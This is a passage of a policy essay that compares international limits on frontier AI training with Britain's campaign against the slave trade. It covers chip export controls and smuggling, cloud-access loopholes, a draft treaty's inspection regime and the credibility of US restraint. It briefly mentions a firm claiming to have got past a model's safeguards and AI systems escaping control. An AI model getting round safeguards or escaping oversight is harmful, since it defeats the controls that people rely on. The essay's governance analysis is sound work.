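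Business users' interests would depend on whether a law let them buy foreign AI. Sanders's moratorium would allow it, so American companies could rent models trained in foreign data centres, much as British shoppers could buy Cuban and Brazilian sugar after 1846. These rentals would help finance the competitors of restricted American developers, who would then have a strong reason to want foreign limits. Their former customers would have a reason to oppose such limits.

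The superintelligence ban would work more like the sugar tariff before 1846. It forbids deploying any system with a banned trait, no matter who built it, so American companies could not switch to a more powerful Chinese model with such a trait. American developers would keep more of their home market and have less reason to press for limits abroad. They would still lose customers in other countries, as British planters did on the European continent.

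The planters' example also raises some doubt about how AI developers would use their influence. By the time the planters most wanted enforcement, they no longer had the power to get it. AI developers are far richer and more influential than the planters were in 1849, so they are better able to get a government to act abroad, but also to get it to drop the limit at home. So far, when developers have lobbied successfully over binding rules in the American states, they have lobbied for weaker ones.

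### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Everyone who favours conditional restraint needs some agreement with China. Sanders urged Trump to use Xi's state visit in September to seek limits on AI, including a ban on superintelligence. Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

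The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

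None of this limits what a company in either country may train. The published commitments are about as vague as the Vienna declaration of 1815, and neither has any means of enforcement. An incident channel could still be useful because it lets each government warn the other about a dangerous system without giving up any of its own work.

Neither government came to the talks with a burdensome limit at home that it wanted the other to copy. Trump had just told the UN that America meant to stay ahead, and China's rules did not restrict frontier training. The pressure that the five-link claim describes therefore did not bring them together. Shared fear of accidents is a more likely reason, given the subjects they chose, though each may also have hoped to slow the other down.

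## What a restricting state could use against others, and whether they would believe its motive

The United States already tries to stop Chinese companies from training frontier AI, but it puts no such limit on its own. Britain was in much the same position in 1806, when Parliament cut off the supply of captives to rival colonies while British colonies could still buy them. If the United States later restricted its own developers, it would therefore start with enforcement tools it has used before.

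### Chips and the machines that make them

Export controls on chips deny a rival the hardware for training, so the state imposing them doesn't have to detect the training. They are possible because so few companies make the hardware. According to Barnett, a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and only a handful of suppliers sell the memory and lithography machines those factories need. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a country that cannot buy the machines has no quick substitute.

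Chinese companies still found ways around the American controls of 2022 to 2024. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that the rules made too little allowance for how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and relied too much on a limit on the speed of connections between chips. Manufacturers could evade that limit by understating the speed or letting buyers change it after the sale. In September 2023 a new Huawei phone contained a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, although the controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from making anything more advanced than 14 or 16 nanometres.

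Smuggling is another gap. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If one developer had them all, they could fill one of the largest frontier data centres now under construction. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, because China counts where a server originated and Taiwan counts where it went first. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. The total is uncertain because the trade figures also cover ordinary servers and the estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells this kind of data.

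American policy has also changed direction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, used to presume it would refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. To create demand for Chinese chips, Beijing then discouraged Chinese developers from buying the H200, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). An embargo gives little leverage over a government already willing to do without the product.

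### Rented computing power

A company that cannot import chips can still use them over the internet in someone else's data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this "a path of least resistance" around the controls. For nearly twenty years the US government did not treat supplying cloud computing power as an export, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The House of Representatives voted to change this in January 2026, but the bill still needed to pass the Senate.

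In November the Commerce Department closed part of the gap without waiting for Congress. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies even if only the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in such a country, much as the judges at Freetown looked past a ship's papers to its owners.

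The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary had judged the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia then told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused related loans. But they note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

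Cloud rental is a loophole in controls aimed at one rival, but it could help a government enforce the same limit on everyone. Barnett recommends cloud access over chip sales to small buyers because it keeps the hardware in a few large sites that inspectors can find. A Chinese company that rents from a data centre to evade American controls today could therefore have its training monitored more easily under a treaty.

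### Access to leading models

The order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first American export control on an AI model itself, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration acted after another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards. The administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied even to Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

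This reversed the sequence in the five-link claim. The government asked for a pause, failed to get it, and then imposed controls on foreigners' access that stopped Americans from using the models too. The legal basis for the controls was uncertain. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The Commerce Department soon lifted the controls, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

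Withholding a model denies foreigners a useful tool, but it doesn't stop them from training their own. It can also help foreign developers find customers. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone could download, and advertised its "borderless access". Graylin and Rosenwasser see this release and similar ones in Brazil and Japan as responses to the order. The order may well have influenced the advertising, but Z.ai must have started training the model before the order, since training a leading model takes longer than a day.

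### Markets and sanctions

A government can also keep a foreign developer's products out of its market, as the EU's AI Act allows. This matters most to a company that needs the lost sales to pay for its next model. Exclusion works less well against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government could forbid its companies to use them, but it couldn't easily stop the downloads. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models.

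Sanctions reach beyond the AI industry, so they could seriously damage a small country that defied a limit. But China could retaliate. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and motors, and it helped persuade the EU to back down over aviation emissions by holding up Airbus orders. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI treaty would face only minor material penalties for breaking it and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

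### Inspection under a treaty

None of these measures would tell a government whether a rival that promised to stop had really done so. Inspection could, and it is central to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. Members would treat training runs according to their size:

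- They would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- They would approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.
- They would leave smaller runs alone.

The ceiling is a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times what the ceiling would allow.

To enforce these limits, members' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first have to find the chips, using supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Members would then move any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 for 16 in 2025), or the equivalent, into a monitored data centre. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, but members would work on tamper-resistant devices that could distinguish training a model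 from running a finished one.

At the low end of the range Barnett cites, better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, and governments would check on researchers through interviews and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

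The treaty would deny AI chips and the equipment to make them to countries that stayed out. If one of these countries still worked towards superintelligence, members would turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and could eventually disrupt the work by other means. Every member would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against outsiders. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could together bring in nearly all other states, partly by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure.

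### Data centres compared with slave ships

| | Searching ships | Inspecting computing sites |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector can see | Captives, shackles, planks for a slave deck | Buildings, chips and power use, but not what the chips are computing |
| Evidence that is enough without catching the act | Slaving equipment, once a treaty had an equipment clause | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent outside a monitored site |
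| Who judges | A mixed commission, with a draw to choose an arbitrator if the judges disagreed | A technical body under a council led by the United States and China |
| How the activity moves | New flags, false papers, other stretches of coast | Smuggled chips, rented computing power, training spread over many small sites |
| What a successful inspection achieves | It frees the captives and removes the ship | It stops a training run, but can't remove every copy of a finished model |

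A frontier data centre is much easier to find than a slave ship, because it stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large sites. But a naval officer who opened a hold could see at once whether there were captives inside, whereas an inspector looking at rows of chips can't tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one. The 16-chip limit avoids this difficulty as the equipment clause did, by making it an offence to possess the equipment.

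The two systems would differ most in who judges cases. Britain made most of the captures under its treaties, and its judges at Freetown often heard cases without a foreign colleague. Neither the United States nor China would let the other dominate that way. The draft treaty has a dispute process to prevent unnecessary action against a member, but a dispute between the two leading members would be harder to settle than one between Britain and Brazil.

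A state that had stopped frontier training would, like Britain after its own ban, have no forbidden project for inspectors to find. It would still have military sites and industrial secrets, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among their plan's drawbacks. Barnett cites the START nuclear arms treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep distrust. If nobody trusted the monitoring of AI chips, states could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then also lose the use of existing AI.

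Timing also matters more for AI. A British warship that caught a slaver on the return voyage could still free the captives, but an inspector who discovered a dangerous model after training could no longer be confident of containing it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett says that verifying a developer has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem.

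### Whether restraint weakens the enforcer

Britain kept its whole navy when it gave up the slave trade, and the profits of planters in Cuba and Brazil could not threaten that navy. A state that stops developing AI might lose some of the strength it needs to enforce the limit abroad. Its main target, China, would also be much stronger than Brazil was, and closer to France and the United States in the 1840s, which Britain never forced to accept searches of their ships.

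The state would lose some forms of leverage faster than others. Its power to withhold leading models would shrink fastest, because foreign models would soon be as good. Chip controls should last longer, since they depend on factories and machines that a ban on training leaves in place. But chip makers fund new designs from sales, and a ban would reduce their domestic sales. The leverage from market access and sanctions depends on the size of the economy, so it would weaken noticeably only if AI made rival economies grow much faster.

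Military power is the hardest to judge. *Demonstrating Restraint* says that much more powerful AI might enable new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and skilful foreign influence operations, among other things. It also stresses that nobody knows whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. If it could, a state that stopped alone might become unable to enforce anything; otherwise, that state would keep most of its power to act abroad.

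Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Britain took 43 years after banning its own slave trade to get Brazil to enforce a ban. An American government would have all its tools from the start, but it would have to use them quickly. If the United States and China stopped together, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The most capable enforcer would therefore be a coalition that included the main rival, and a state is more likely to form one by offering to stop if the rival does too than by coercing it.

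### Whether slowing the leader slows the followers

An American halt would damage American power less if Chinese developers depended on American work, because they would slow down too. They could learn from American developers by training on text that American models produce, reading published research, or copying released products.

The evidence for this dependence is mostly indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their rules against using their models' output to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). This suggests that competitors benefit from training on that output, but not how much. American companies also still publish useful research. Barnett cites recent papers from frontier companies on training a model across separate sites.

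Epoch AI measured a gap between the two countries' models that is consistent with dependence but could also appear if both countries were advancing independently at similar speeds. The June order doesn't settle the question either, because it lasted less than three weeks and did not affect training.

Chinese developers depend more clearly on American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology expects H200 sales to help China build better frontier models, and the smuggling that Nanos and colleagues describe suggests strong demand for even better chips. A halt to American training would not remove this dependence, but Washington would have to combine the halt with export controls to use the dependence to slow China.

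Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that controls weaken this dependence over time. They say that three years of restrictions forced China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry, and that its gap with the United States narrowed. The gap might have narrowed further without the controls, so the trend alone doesn't show that the controls backfired. But some other countries now build on Chinese models instead of American ones. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both based on Alibaba's Qwen models. An American halt would do little to slow these developers as long as Alibaba kept releasing better models.

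Even followers that rely heavily on the leader could catch up with what it had already released. Their dependence would slow them more once they reached the frontier and had to make discoveries themselves. By then the leader would have lost its advantage, but slower progress would still give the world some time.

### How governments could lose the power to enforce

Barnett describes several ways in which governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, and groups them under four headings.

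- **Hardware.** Chips could spread too widely to track, or developers could learn to deceive the monitoring devices.
- **Training thresholds.** Better algorithms or training across many small sites could let developers build dangerous models without breaking the limit.
- **Dangerous models.** Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who could run it, which takes only a few chips.
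- **Politics.** Economies could come to depend on AI, companies could lobby against limits, or states could refuse inspection or go to war.

Barnett also rates how reversible each development is. Governments could reverse a refusal to allow inspections, the influence of AI companies or a lack of will to enforce, but undoing algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. If a government waits for favourable politics, enforcement may therefore no longer be technically possible.

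Barnett counts models that can substantially speed up AI research as dangerous because they could find better algorithms even if nobody trained a larger model. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that such models are close or already here. If so, limiting training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to monitor how companies use their existing models.

Unilateral restraint could slow or speed up this loss of control. If a leading developer stops inventing and publishing better algorithms, training limits remain effective for longer. But if the work moves to countries that refuse inspection, or if states expecting a ban stockpile chips, a later treaty will be harder to enforce.

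Barnett is optimistic that leaders worried enough to restrain their own country's AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. This is a selection effect, because the same fear would lead to both policies. His prediction also depends on leaders staying worried, and a government that adopted a limit under public pressure might not care enough to risk a confrontation with China.

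### The exit problem

A treaty that is easy to leave attracts more members, but each member must then worry that the others will leave. Finke recommends a five-year treaty capping training, during which a new organisation would work out what developers and governments must achieve before anyone raises the cap. Both would have to be ready for AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

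If a cap has a fixed end date, companies that expect it to lapse can spend its last years preparing to race. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would stay in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Companies would then have no end date to prepare for, but governments may be less willing to join a treaty with no foreseeable end.

Finke's four-month withdrawal clause would let members leave just when an outsider was catching up and most needed restraining. He would drop the clause if no outsider could catch up. If one could, members might still be able to leave without the clause. General international law lets a state leave a treaty in limited cases after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's progress could count as one.

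Arms control offers a precedent. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", which were threats from groups and states that were not party to the treaty.

Britain had an easier decision when its right to search Brazilian ships expired in 1845. It had no wish to return to the slave trade itself, so it could pass Aberdeen's Act and keep searching the ships. A government whose AI treaty expired would have to decide whether to keep restraining others or resume development, and resuming would be easier.

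### How other countries read American limits

The American government has given China good reason to think that American AI controls are about staying ahead. According to the text quoted by Johnson, the November rule will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips. In its announcement, BIS (2026) called the United States the global leader in the technology and promised to promote its adoption around the world. The announcement gave national security as the reason for the rule and mentioned no danger that the two countries share.

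The rule also came out in the week of President Trump's talks with Xi in Shenzhen. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was divided over chip sales and was preparing for a Chinese response. In its announcement, BIS credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chinese officials would find it hard to tell which part of the American government spoke for its long-term intentions.

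Graylin and Rosenwasser infer from China's response to the H200 that it isn't sprinting towards artificial general intelligence, because a country in a sprint would take the better chip. Beijing might equally expect a long race and want an industry that Washington can't cut off. In either case, it evidently doesn't trust the United States to remain a reliable supplier. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the June order spread the same distrust among American allies and customers, although their evidence is mostly advertising by competing companies.

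If the United States had a binding limit on its own developers, it could answer doubts about its motive by saying that it was asking China to accept a rule that already applied to American companies. It can't say that today. Britain's experience suggests that this would only partly help, since banning its own slave trade did not stop the French and Americans from distrusting its searches of ships. China could also suspect that a joint cap would preserve America's advantage, since American companies would keep their better models and larger data centres. Scher and colleagues expect the opposite, and list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

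### What would make a limit believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about restraint in using powerful AI, not in building it, but its analysis of signals helps show when other states would believe that a limit on development is real.

Private assurances are weak evidence because they cost nothing. A government can make a promise more credible in four ways:

- It can tie its hands, for example with a public promise that would damage its reputation if it broke it.
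- It can pay a cost at once that it never gets back.
- It can commit itself to costs that continue whatever it does later.
- It can pay a cost that it recovers only by keeping its word, such as assets that it would forfeit by breaking the promise.

*Demonstrating Restraint* finds that the second and third ways work badly for a state about to gain overwhelming power. An aggressive government would make the same sacrifices as a peaceful one, because it would gain even more from keeping its rivals calm until it was ready. Public promises are also hard to trust, since a dominant state might no longer care about its reputation. Reassurance is difficult too, because governments change and a new one may have different aims.

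A halt to training avoids much of this difficulty. An aggressive state that really stops gives up the power it hoped to abuse, so it gains little by pretending to be peaceful. But it gains a great deal if it can stop in public and continue in secret, so the credibility of a halt depends heavily on inspection. The British, by contrast, could give up slaving without foreign inspectors in Bristol or Liverpool, because the absence of British slave ships would soon have been obvious.

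A new government could still restart training, because a country that stops keeps its chips and engineers. Finke notes that the United States has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and started to withdraw again. A limit passed by Congress would be harder to reverse than a president's order, but foreign governments would still have to consider that it might be repealed after the next election.

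The limit would also have to bind companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. They consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, so a US government promise about its own projects would mean little to them while American companies continued their own AI work.

Washington could make its motive more believable by opening American data centres to Chinese inspectors before China opened its own. It would risk exposing secrets and give up the chance to secretly continue the AI work it had restricted. A government that wanted only to stay ahead would be reluctant to do either.
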